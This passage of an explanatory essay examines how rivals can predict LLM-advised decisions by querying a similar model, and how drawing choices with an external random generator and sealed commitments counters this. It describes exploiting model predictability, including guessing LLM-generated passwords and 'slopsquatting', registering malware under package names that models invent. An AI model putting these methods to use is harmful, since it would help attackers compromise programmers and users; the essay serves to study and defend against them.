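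How much a client's own opinion affects the advice depends on the model. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) made six models pick a side on questions with no correct answer, then had users who leaned one way ask them for advice. All six pushed their own side more when advising than when asked to write an argument for a given side. On public policy, some models agreed with the user almost completely, while others kept their own position or declined to take one. An opponent predicting the advice needs to guess the client's leaning only if the model goes along with it.

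Context that both sides can see gives an advisor no protection, even if it changes the advisor's behavior, because an opponent can include the same context when querying a similar model. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 320 conflict games. War broke out in 65% of the basic games, but in all of the games where the players knew that play would stop after ten rounds.

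Private context is also a poor substitute for a deliberately chosen mix. Nobody sets its proportions, so the client may choose Leeds 95% of the time when it should do so 50% of the time. Private context also changes slowly. The warehouse stays in Bristol from one decision to the next, so each decision gives the rival more evidence of its location, whereas past coin flips don't help the rival predict the next one.

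### Inconsistent advice in military crises

Research on military crises gives the objection some of its best support. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models for advice to an American president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. They sampled 20 replies to the same prompt and scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gives a score of about 0.08, and they treated 0.25 or more as a sign of different meaning. All five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, exceeded that level. In one GPT-4 pair that scored 0.73, one reply recommended withdrawing a damaged destroyer for repairs and the other spending $200 million to speed up automated defences.

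The paper's detailed results suggest that rewording a prompt offers less protection than the abstract implies. The abstract states that rewording can cause more inconsistency than random sampling does. But 20 versions of the prompt with the same meaning, run at a temperature of 0, produced replies that differed significantly less than repeated replies to one prompt at a temperature of 1. Rewording had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.2. Larger changes, such as a different crisis or country, had about the same effect as a temperature of 0.6 to 0.8 in most of the models.

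These models are now old, and the score compares whole texts instead of recommended actions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) had eight newer models choose from fixed options. They gave each model 9,514 prompts five times, shuffling the options each time.

| Decision | Number of options | Prompts on which all five replies agreed |
|---|---|---|
| How far to escalate a crisis | 5 | 43% |
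| Whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement | 2 | 65% |
| How strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme | 3 | 63% |
| Whether to pursue nuclear weapons | 2 | 99% |

Jensen and colleagues conclude that answers which change when someone repeats the question are not a sound basis for high-stakes decisions, but an adversary may still find such answers easy to predict. On 67% of prompts about escalation, at least four of the five replies agreed, and on 85% or more, at least three did. The most common answer therefore made up about 79% of replies on average. Its true share must be somewhat lower, since the most common answer in a small sample partly reflects luck, but a random guess among five options would be right only 20% of the time.

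The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of replies when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. An adversary knows which state it faces, so this difference doesn't make the advice harder for it to predict. Adding sentences about threats to the state's survival and possible nuclear strikes changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points.

The choice of surrogate mattered more. Twenty-seven of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation, but none differed significantly on whether to pursue nuclear weapons.

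Developers may also remove the little protection a client gets when an opponent doesn't know how they worded their question. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes training models to give the same recommendation however a user phrases the question, because businesses need consistency for trust and compliance.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thought that armed forces need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. They base this argument on the work of the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz and do not measure the effect. Their argument is about what commanders fail to notice rather than whether an enemy can predict their next move, but an enemy with a similar model could test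 many deceptions on it and choose one that the model failed to detect.

### A password that the first guess finds

An opponent can query a model repeatedly to learn which outputs it favors. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026) describes 50 separate conversations in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password. The model gave the same 16-character password in 18 of them. An attacker who knew this would succeed on the first guess about 36% of the time, although with only 50 conversations the true rate could be 13 points higher or lower. Popular strength calculators rated a password of this kind at about 100 bits, which would mean a blind search needs around 2¹⁰⁰ guesses.

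The researchers used a temperature of 0.7. At a temperature of 1, the highest allowed, the same password appeared in two of ten replies. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed strong patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's passwords began with "v".

Some AI programming assistants could run a proper random generator but did not always do so. Anthropic's Claude Code usually ran one when the researchers asked it to "generate" a password, but wrote the password without one when they asked it to "suggest" a password.

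The case shows that a surrogate can reveal an exact answer among an enormous number of possibilities. But a request for a password involves no private facts, so the attacker has to guess almost none of the context. An attacker can also often try several passwords, while the appliance maker's rival can afford only one campaign.

The set-up seems to matter even here. Most of Irregular's Claude Opus passwords began with a capital letter, but GitGuardian reports that Claude Opus's passwords always began with a lower-case one. An attacker who learned the first pattern would do badly against passwords that followed the second.

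GitGuardian also looked for such passwords in real use. Of 34 million passwords found on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, it classified about 28,000, or 0.08%, as generated by language models. It concluded that the problem is not widespread, even though it sells tools that detect leaked passwords. It showed how a password-cracking program could use its statistical models, but reported no real attack.

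### Invented software packages

Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In what security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker can query a model, note an invented name and register malicious code under it. A programmer who later gets the same recommendation and follows it will install the attacker's code.

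Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *Package Hallucinations* and collected 205,474 different invented package names. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat*, when the researchers ran the same prompts ten more times, 43% of the invented names came back every time and 39% never came back. An attacker can therefore find the names that keep recurring by repeating the query.

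Churilov repeated the study with five newer models and at first reported 127 package names that all five had invented. In November 2026 Churilov corrected the figure to 104 after checking the live registries. Most of the removed names came from correct code that used a real package whose module has a different name. The 104 shared names are under 5% of the 2,282 different names the five models invented.

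Models from the same developer were not especially good surrogates for each other. On average, two models shared 22% of the names that either invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared 18%, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34%.

There is some evidence of real attacks. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, and at least one of these packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the registries removed them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that about half of the 179 suspicious names suggested by models that run on a user's own computer belonged to registered packages. Some resembled the names of popular packages, but the test relied on unusual registry details and did not establish that any of the packages were malicious.

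None of this proves that an attacker found a name by querying a model. Just over half of Churilov's 104 shared names differ by one character from a real package, so an attacker counting on typing mistakes might have chosen them anyway. Churilov's list was also accidentally public for six months without noticeably increasing registrations. About 1% of the names on it were registered, the same as for names that had never been published.

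Slopsquatting depends on the same five links as the rival's scheme, but it can succeed even when each link is much weaker. Registering a name is free, so an attacker can register hundreds and wait for any programmer to install one. The appliance maker's rival has to be right about one company at one moment, and pays for a whole campaign if it is wrong. There appears to be no published case of a company or an army predicting an opponent's decision by querying its AI advisor. Such cases would be hard to find, because a campaign in the right city looks the same whether the rival used a surrogate model, a good analyst or luck.

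## How can advice be randomized on purpose?

A client can make a rival's queries nearly worthless by letting a random draw outside the model settle the final choice. The rival can still find out which city the chatbot favours, but that preference no longer decides where the company opens. For the appliance maker, the steps would be:

1. The model proposes options, and the managing director adds any it missed.
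2. The director and the finance staff estimate what each combination of choices would be worth to the company and to the rival. The model can draft these figures, but people who know the business should approve them before anyone makes a draw.
3. A program computes the equilibrium mix.
4. A secure random generator outside the model draws one option with those probabilities.
5. Someone other than the director records the probabilities and the result, so that others can review them later.
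6. The director acts on the result.

In the version of the company's choice that calls for mixing, Leeds earns £500,000 a year without the rival's campaign and £250,000 with it, while Bristol earns £300,000 without it and £150,000 with it. A campaign in the city the company chose therefore costs it £250,000 in Leeds and £150,000 in Bristol. As with the three unequal roads, the best mix makes the rival's average damage the same in both places, so the company should choose Leeds with probability 3/8 and Bristol with probability 5/8. It then averages £281,250 a year wherever the rival campaigns. A rival that knew the company's plan could hold it to an average of £275,000 if the company tossed a coin, and to £250,000 if it always chose Leeds.

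An eight-sided die is enough for this decision, with 1 to 3 meaning Leeds and 4 to 8 meaning Bristol. A program is more practical for frequent decisions, but it should use a cryptographically secure random number generator. Irregular describes this kind of generator as central to any strong password generator because its output is very hard to predict. With an ordinary generator, an opponent who guesses the starting value can reproduce every later draw.

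The 3/8 figure assumes that the rival only wants to hurt the company. If the rival gained the same amount from a well-aimed campaign in either city, the company's equilibrium mix would be even. The company would still average £281,250, but only if the rival also played its equilibrium mix. A client that can't tell what its rival wants can use the 3/8 mix anyway, because it requires only the client's own figures and guarantees the same average.

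The director may find the last step the hardest. If the director dislikes Leeds and rolls once more whenever the first roll selects it, the probability of choosing Leeds falls from 3/8 to 9/64, or about 14%. A rival that knew this could campaign in Bristol and hold the company to about £199,000, less than it would get by always choosing Leeds.

### Why the model shouldn't make the draw

Explaining in the prompt why randomness matters does not make a model choose at random. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had three Gemini models act as a security patrol that inspects one of four servers. They warned the models of an adaptive attacker and told them to select each server with equal probability. In 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected one server about 70% of the time and another about 30%, and almost never inspected the other two.

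In this game the attacker targets the server the model guards least often, instead of predicting its most common choice. If the patrol guards all four servers equally often, an attack succeeds 75% of the time, because three servers are unguarded at any moment. Against the Gemini models, an attacker who knew their patrol patterns would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time.

A random-number tool helps only if the model has to use its output. Foster did not require this, and some models mostly skipped the tool when one action carried a large prize. If a model ignores the draw in 40% of its decisions and always takes the same one of four equal roads instead, it uses that road 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 55% of the time.

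The client's software can avoid this by asking the model only for options and payoffs, then making the draw itself. It can then ask the model to plan for the chosen city without mentioning the other one, so the model has no chance to reopen the decision. The prompt can also include a random number. Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models can turn such a number into a choice with the required probabilities, although they can make mistakes when the conversion is complicated.

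### A perfect draw from a short list

A random draw can only pick from the options the model lists. If four roads are equally good but the model lists only two, an even draw sends the convoy down each one half the time. An ambusher who gets the same two roads from a surrogate model catches 50% of convoys instead of 25%. Drawing from a list that includes *k* of *n* equally good options has an exploitability of at least 1/*k* − 1/*n*, however good the random generator is.

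| Roads on the list | How the planner chooses | Convoys caught by a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | Evenly at random | 50% |
| All four | Favourite road 80% of the time | 80% |
| All four | Evenly at random | 25% |

The planner therefore needs both a varied list and a random choice, and a method that supplies one may do nothing for the other.

If someone estimates the payoffs, leaving out a good option is usually worse than including a bad one, because the equilibrium calculation can give a bad option a probability of zero but can't add an option that isn't on the list. A client who skips the calculation and picks from a long list with equal probability loses this protection, and can do worse than by not randomizing at all if some options are much better than others.

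A model that keeps giving the same answer can often list many others. Ballestero and colleagues found that their models repeated cities and colours even though they could readily produce many valid answers. Asking for a longer list brings out more of them. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o listed answers to simple questions that each had several correct ones. Lists of up to 10 answers covered 48% of the correct ones, and lists of up to 50 covered 90%.

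Nobody has a complete list of good strategies to check a model's suggestions against. A planner choosing routes could ask several models and combine their lists, but should also ask someone who has driven the roads.

### A random string inside the reply

For clients who can't run a program alongside the chatbot, *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a prompt that tells the model to write a random string of characters and then compute its choice from that string. The idea is that a model is strongly biased when choosing between cities or roads, but less so when writing meaningless characters.

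Models usually do this by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division. Suppose the string is "k7Q". In the standard code for English text, k is 107, 7 is 55 and Q is 81, for a total of 243. For the three unequal roads, the model divides by 7 and gets a remainder of 5. Remainders 0 to 3 mean the valley, 4 and 5 the bridge, and 6 the mountain, so the convoy takes the bridge. If all seven remainders are equally likely, the roads have the correct probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

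Misaki and Akiba asked five models to make choices with stated probabilities. In the first task, the target was 30% heads and 70% tails. In the second, one of nine options had a probability of 36% and the others 8% each. The table shows the average error in samples of 100 replies, measured as the percentage of replies that would have to change to match the target.

| Model | Heads or tails, ordinary prompt | Heads or tails, random string | Nine options, ordinary prompt | Nine options, random string |
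|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.2 | 4.3 | 45.8 | 13.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6 | 4.5 | 60.9 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.7 | 6.2 | 63.8 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 30.0 | 10.8 | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| o4-mini | 28.0 | 13.1 | 23.0 | 14.8 |

A proper random-number program had errors of 4.0 and 12.8 points in samples of the same size, so the two best models came close to true randomness. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often made arithmetic mistakes, and on even choices some did worse with the string than without it.

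The researchers also had a model play ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs, for 100 games each. The programs searched all past moves for patterns, while the model saw no past moves. With the random string, the model's average score was near zero, the equilibrium result. It lost more when the prompt only told it to follow an equilibrium mixed strategy, and lost consistently when it could choose freely.

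This is good evidence that randomizing the advice protects against an opponent that learns only from the game in progress. But an opponent with a surrogate model could collect thousands of replies before the first move and find a bias too small to notice in 100 games.

### How random is the string?

Misaki and Akiba prove that the method's error shrinks as the string gets longer. For the adding method with *M* equally likely options, where *M* is a prime number, the error is at most

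½ × √(*M* − 1) × (2*d*)ⁿ

plus the ordinary sampling error from a limited number of replies. Here *n* is the length of the string, and *d* measures how far the remainder from a single character is from being evenly spread. The first part shrinks with length whenever *d* is below one half.

Suppose there are two options and each character's code is odd 70% of the time, so *d* is 0.2. An opponent who knows this can predict a choice based on one character 70% of the time. If the model adds two characters together, their biases partly cancel and the figure falls to 58%. With 16 characters, it is almost exactly 50%.

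However, this proof assumes that the model chooses each character independently. A second proof allows each character to depend on the earlier ones, but it requires every possible character to have at least some minimum probability at every position. The rule that converts strings into choices must also be picked at random from a suitable family.

To check these assumptions, the researchers examined 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 strings, which averaged 45 characters. They measured how strongly each character depended on the one before it, and whether the codes of characters up to three places apart were independent. The assumptions held approximately, but neither check would detect a model that often wrote the same whole string.

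This can happen when a model writes passwords. In Irregular's test, one password made up 36% of Claude Opus 4.6's replies. If a seed string were that common and the model always converted it in the same way, some action would have a probability of at least 36%. With four equal roads and the other strings spread evenly among them, the model would recommend one road 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.64/4). The second proof would still be correct, but its limit on the error would be too loose to be useful, at more than 36 percentage points for a 16-character string.

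The password test used a different model and a much simpler prompt, so its 36% figure is not an estimate for this method. Misaki and Akiba also found that longer reasoning made another model's random numbers more evenly distributed. A client can check its own set-up by collecting a few hundred strings from the actual prompt and counting the repeats.

A milder version of the problem did occur. In 1,000 heads-or-tails replies from QwQ-32B, 947 strings began with the digit 7. This did no harm when the model used the whole string, but in 50 replies the model used only the first character. Forty-five of those 50 strings began with 7, and 43 of those 45 replies chose tails.

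Longer strings do not always work better in practice. On the nine-option task, DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 45 points with an 8-character string to 14 points with 24 characters, then rose to 26 points with 128 characters, probably because the model made more arithmetic mistakes. The prompt should tell the model to write out its calculation. Otherwise, Misaki and Akiba warn, a reasoning model may make up a calculation without using the string.

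They found that a new random string from an outside program also worked, though slightly less well than the model's own string when the target probabilities were unequal. They also gave DeepSeek-R1 random-number tools for open-ended requests, but it often called them incorrectly. This is a weaker objection to using tools now, since all six of Foster's newer models almost always used such a tool when the prompt stated the probabilities.

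### More variety, but not the right odds

Other remedies make a model's answers more varied without aiming at any stated probabilities. They can improve the list of options, but they can't replace drawing one at random.

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting the model for several answers at once (five in their standard prompt), each with a probability. The method relies on the fact that a narrow model's most likely reply depends on the kind of request. The most likely reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but when the model is asked for a distribution of jokes, its most likely reply is a varied set.

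In creative writing, verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary prompting did. After DPO, one 70-billion-parameter model kept 24% of the base model's diversity with ordinary prompting and 67% with verbalized sampling. The standard version of verbalized sampling lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models. In larger models, versions that added reasoning or several rounds of requests improved quality instead.

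Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, may add little diversity beyond asking for a plain list. When people rated how different pairs of jokes were from 1 to 4, ordinary prompting scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and verbalized sampling 3.01. The advantage over a plain list was larger for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* found that verbalized sampling covered about as many correct answers as asking for all of them, or fewer.

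The probabilities are also unsuited to a game, because Zhang and colleagues designed the method to recover the mixture that the model learned from its original training text. When Claude Sonnet 4 gave probabilities for naming US states, they closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of such text. For Leeds and Bristol, the probabilities would at best reflect how often writers recommend each city, and a rival could get the same ones from the same chatbot. The appliance maker should keep the list and compute its own probabilities.

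Rotating among several models is another way to add variety. If three chatbots recommend Leeds 95%, 90% and 10% of the time, a company that picks one of them at random for each decision will get Leeds 65% of the time. The pick should be random because a rival could learn a fixed schedule. But a rival that knows which three models the company uses can query all of them and calculate the same 65%, which is well above the 37.5% the company needs.

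Rotation also helps less when models resemble each other. Suppose two clients each pick one of the same four models at random, so they use the same model a quarter of the time. For ordinary open-ended requests, Ballestero and colleagues measured average agreement rates of 58% between answers from the same model and 36% between answers from different models. At those rates, the two clients would get the same answer 0.25 × 58% + 0.75 × 36%, or about 42% of the time. Rotation would change almost nothing when nearly every leading model recommends the same strategy. Including weaker models can also lower the quality of the advice.

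Developers can train the model itself to give more varied replies. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes how DPO chooses its pairs of replies. DPO typically contrasts the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one. The new method collects many replies to a prompt, scores them, and trains the model to favour the most unusual of the high-scoring replies over the most common of the low-scoring ones. If most of the good replies recommended Leeds and a few recommended Bristol, training would favour a Bristol reply.

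The researchers started from a Llama 3.1 model that named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. After training, the most common names appeared at more similar rates. The characters' names, birthplaces and jobs were up to 45.6% more diverse than after ordinary DPO, with better quality scores in that comparison. On a story-writing task, diversity rose by 74.6% with similar quality.

The method aims to make all good replies about equally likely, which would suit the four equal roads but not the three unequal ones. Whoever runs the training also has to decide how good a reply must be to count.

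Newer training methods let users control the variety of a model's answers. *PRISM* (2026) reports preserving diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to vary its answers according to a special marker in its input. A program could choose that marker at random, with any probabilities the client wanted, but this would protect the client only if each marker reliably led to a different action.

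### Training on the desired mix

Supervised fine-tuning can teach a model a stated distribution if the training examples follow it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* tested this with answers to three large opinion surveys. The researchers told four small models which demographic group to represent. They then measured how often two answers from the same model matched, and compared this with how often two real people in that group gave the same answer.

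Before training, three of the four models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, every model's typical repetition rate on every survey was within 10% of the human rate. Training on fewer examples could increase repetition. The fourth model started closest to the human rate, but early in training its answers on one survey matched 2.2 times as often as people's did. The same approach can make a model's stances on contested questions follow the spread of opinion in a population.

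A model can repeat itself at the right rate and still give the wrong mix of recommendations. A model that recommended Leeds 5/8 of the time would repeat itself exactly as often as one that recommended it 3/8 of the time, but only the second would be right for the appliance maker. The paper proves the converse, that a model whose probabilities are close enough to the target must also repeat itself at nearly the right rate.

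A developer could train a model on thousands of sample answers that a program has drawn at random from an equilibrium mix. This might suit an organisation that faces the same game every day, such as one that sends convoys along the same three roads. But if one road became safer or a fourth opened, the correct probabilities would change and the model would need retraining. A planner who made the random draw outside the model would only have to recalculate the mix.

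## Can a randomized advisor be transparent without helping its opponent?

A client that makes a decision at random may still have to explain it to a board, an insurer or the public, and an opponent can read the explanation too. What the opponent gains depends on what the client reveals and when. The client could disclose its method (how it lists options, computes their probabilities and draws one), its payoffs (what each outcome is worth to it), the probabilities themselves, or the result of the draw.

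| | Disclosed before the action | Disclosed after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Harmless if chance really decides | Harmless if chance really decides |
| Payoffs | Can expose business or military secrets | Can still expose them |
| Probabilities | Harmless for an equilibrium mix in a zero-sum game | Matters only if the client will face the same decision again |
| Draw | Gives the action away | Harmless if later draws are independent |

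### Publishing the odds

In the game with three unequal roads, suppose the ambusher reads in a newspaper that the convoy uses the valley, bridge and mountain roads with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. It still destroys an average of 4/7 of a lorry per trip wherever it waits, as the minimax theorem guarantees. If it also learned each morning's draw, it would always wait on the convoy's road and destroy an average of 4/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2 + 1/7 × 4 = 12/7 lorries per trip, three times as many.

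An opponent can learn the result of a random draw that happens too early. Kovařík and colleagues describe a player who picks at random among three rock-paper-scissors programs, each of which always plays a different move. Each move has the optimal one-in-three chance of being played, but an opponent that can simulate the chosen program learns the move. A company that picked one of three chatbots at random in January and followed its advice all year would have the same problem if each chatbot rarely varied its answer.

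Publishing the wrong mix increases the planner's losses. If the planner uses each of the three roads a third of the time, it loses an average of 4/7 of a lorry per trip while the ambusher keeps to its own equilibrium mix. The average rises to 4/3 once the ambusher reads the odds and always waits on the mountain road.

A wrong payoff has a similar effect. Suppose an ambush on the mountain would destroy eight lorries, not the four the planner estimated. An ambusher that knows this and reads the published mix will wait on the mountain and destroy an average of 8/7 of a lorry per trip. With the right estimate, the planner could have limited the average loss to 8/13 of a lorry.

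The probabilities can also reveal payoffs that the client meant to keep private. In the road game, each road's probability is inversely proportional to the loss there, so anyone who reads 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 can work out that the losses are in the ratio 1:2:4. If the appliance maker published its mix of 3/8 for Leeds and 5/8 for Bristol, readers could work out that a campaign would cost it five-thirds as much in Leeds as in Bristol. That wouldn't help the rival in this game, but it might help a landlord in Leeds negotiating the rent.

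### When announcing the odds pays

In games that are not zero-sum, a player can sometimes gain by announcing the probabilities with which it will choose each action. In a two-player Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and plays a best response. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that if the leader in such a game can commit to probabilities, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as when both players move at once. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

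Suppose the appliance maker's rival gains equally from a well-aimed campaign in either city. It will then campaign wherever the company is more likely to open. The company's average yearly earnings depend on the odds it announces:

| Announced chance of Leeds | Where the rival should campaign | Company's earnings if the rival picks Bristol | If the rival picks Leeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | Bristol | £281,250 | £281,250 |
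| 45% | Bristol | £307,500 | £277,500 |
| 49% | Bristol | £321,500 | £275,500 |
| 50% | Either | £325,000 | £275,000 |
| 51% | Leeds | £328,500 | £274,500 |

If both sides choose at the same time, the company averages £281,250 in equilibrium. It earns about £40,000 more by announcing a 49% chance of choosing Leeds, because this steers the campaign to Bristol, where it does the company less damage.

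But the rival has to believe the announcement. Once the rival has booked its campaign in Bristol, the company would earn £500,000 by opening in Leeds, so it has a strong incentive to do that instead of randomizing with the odds it announced. A rival that expects this will ignore the announcement.

Steering is also fragile. At 49%, the rival has a 51% chance of being right if it picks Bristol and a 49% chance if it picks Leeds, so a small misjudgement by the rival or a slight preference for Leeds could cost the company £46,000. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) proved in *Pure or Unstable* that this fragility is nearly universal. If the leader's payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 its best commitment is either a pure strategy or a mix to which the follower has another, equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. The company's best commitment,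 at exactly 50%, is such a mix. Announcing 45% costs the company £17,500 relative to the theoretical maximum but gives the rival a clearer reason to choose Bristol.

This fragility can't arise in a zero-sum game, because two replies that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader. The 37.5% mix is also safe, because the company earns the same wherever the rival campaigns, so it can publish the mix without needing anyone to believe it.

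### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used computer-generated random schedules in public view. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes the program, ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). In August 2007 it began choosing where to put vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November it began choosing which terminals the dog units should patrol. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) reports that before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint a day in a fixed, repeating sequence, so a patient observer could have predicted the next one.

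ARMOR treats the police as the leader in a Stackelberg game. Its designers estimated how likely each of several types of attacker was, and what the police and each type would gain or lose from every combination of checkpoints and target. The program computes the best mix of checkpoint placements for the police to commit to and draws a schedule from it. In one of their examples, the police can staff two of three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C. A likely mix is A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15%, and B and C 15%. Roads A and B then each have a checkpoint 85% of the time, and C has one 30% of the time.

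The designers estimated that three dog units scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six scheduled with equal odds for every option. The comparison used the payoffs that ARMOR had optimized, so ARMOR was bound to do at least as well with the same number of dog units. It shows how much the right odds matter if the payoffs are right. When Taylor and colleagues multiplied the estimated losses from successful attacks by four, the checkpoint strategies hardly changed, but they warn that other errors in the payoffs could change a schedule arbitrarily. They also varied how attackers choose between equally good targets, the weakness that concerns Bulinski and colleagues, and found little effect on the dog patrols.

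Laboratory tests came closer to measuring the effect of disclosure. Volunteers played attackers trying to steal gold that pirates were guarding, and earned money according to their success. Some could see the defender's probabilities perfectly, some partly and some not at all. ARMOR's mix beat equal odds in every condition, often by a large margin. This result compares the two mixes at each level of disclosure, so it doesn't show whether disclosure made ARMOR's mix less effective.

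Results at the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints. But the police had also received a larger budget and were running more checkpoints, and nobody can count the attacks a schedule deterred.

The police disclosed the method but withheld other details. Newspapers and television covered ARMOR, and Taylor and colleagues argue that knowing about the system does not make it less effective and that its visibility helps deter attackers. The designers published how often each checkpoint had operated but labeled the checkpoints with arbitrary numbers. They were less careful about the number of attacker types, which they call secure information in one section and give as four in another.

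Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, report that the police kept using ARMOR for ten years. Related programs have scheduled air marshals on American flights since 2009 and, later, Coast Guard patrols, which became less predictable according to the Coast Guard's own data. The best field evidence comes from fare inspections on trains in Los Angeles, which Fave et al. (2014) describe in *Game-Theoretic Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*. An early version of the scheduling program failed because late trains and medical emergencies kept interrupting the officers, so the researchers redesigned it to allow for interruptions. In a 21-day trial in 2013, officers following the new schedules caught significantly more fare evaders than those following the usual ones. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) adds that the usual schedules had the benefit of real-time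 knowledge. However, fare evaders probably hadn't worked out the odds of inspection under either kind of schedule, so the trial is better evidence that the scheduling was good than that disclosing the odds is safe.

### Sealing a draw

A planner can prove how it made a draw without revealing the result in advance. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) recommends cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A simple version uses a cryptographic hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same fingerprint, or to recover a long random file from its fingerprint.

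For the three-road convoy, the steps could be:

1. The planner publishes the probabilities and the same divide-by-7 rule that turned a random string into a road, in which a remainder of 4 or 5 means the bridge.
2. The planner generates a secret random number, the seed, and publishes its fingerprint with the date of the trip. Suppose the seed is 58,214.
3. An independent body then draws a number from 0 to 6 in public. Suppose it draws 3.
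4. The planner adds the two numbers to get 58,217. Dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 5, so the convoy takes the bridge.
5. After the convoy arrives, the planner publishes the seed. Anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint and repeat the sum.

The ambusher sees the 3 but not the seed, so it can't work out the remainder. A real seed must be far longer than five digits, because a computer could fingerprint all 100,000 five-digit numbers almost instantly and find the one that matches. Sealing only the word "bridge" would be even weaker, since the ambusher would need to try just three words.

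The public number stops the planner from cheating. Without it, a planner that wanted the valley could keep generating seeds until one gave the valley, which would take 1.75 tries on average at a 4/7 chance each time, and publish only that seed's fingerprint. Kroll and colleagues call this "shopping" for a result and note that a computer can try thousands or millions of draws in minutes. In the steps above, the planner fixes its seed before it knows the public number. If at least one of the two numbers is equally likely to leave each remainder, and neither side knows the other's number when it chooses, the total is equally likely to leave each remainder too. So the public doesn't have to trust the planner's seed, and the planner doesn't have to trust the independent body's number. The planner and the independent body could still cheat together, which is one reason to combine numbers from several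 sources.

Kroll and colleagues apply these methods to the lottery that awards 50,000 American residence visas a year. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could rerun a draw to check it. In the lottery for the 2012 fiscal year, programming errors and lax management produced incorrect results. A lottery can publish its winners straight away, but a convoy has to keep its seed secret until the trip is over. It also needs a new seed for each trip, because revealing a reused seed would reveal the roads chosen for later trips.

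A client can't seal a draw that an ordinary commercial chatbot makes by sampling, because the client never sees the random numbers that the developer's program used. The client needs an external randomizer to seal the draw, just as it does to get the odds right.

### What an opened seal proves

The opened seal proves that the planner fixed its seed before the public number appeared, and that the published rule selected the bridge. Proving that the convoy took the bridge requires a separate record. The seal also doesn't prove that the seed stayed secret, and an insider who sees the seed can sell it. Kroll and colleagues describe an employee of an American lottery association who installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets.

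A planner could also claim to have lost the seed when the result is embarrassing. The fingerprint shows that the planner committed to some value, so an overseer can penalize the planner for failing to reveal it, or assume the worst about what it was.

Above all, a draw can be carried out correctly even if the mix it comes from is badly chosen. If a language model omitted the safest road or badly misjudged the losses on another, the planner could seal and open every draw perfectly and still lose convoys. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about verified software, which can match its specification exactly even when the specification is unlawful or bad policy. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, adds that randomizing a decision or fixing its constraints in advance can't guarantee that it is unbiased, because bias often comes from wider social processes and not from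 the code.

A reviewer needs the payoffs to judge whether a mix was wise, but the client may want to keep them private. A zero-knowledge proof can help with part of this, because it lets someone prove a statement about sealed information without revealing it. The appliance maker could seal its payoffs, its method of calculation and its result, then prove that the method and payoffs produced that result without disclosing its expected earnings in Leeds. Outsiders would know that the company had followed its own figures, but someone it trusts would still have to read the figures to judge whether they were sensible.

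### Hiding the method instead

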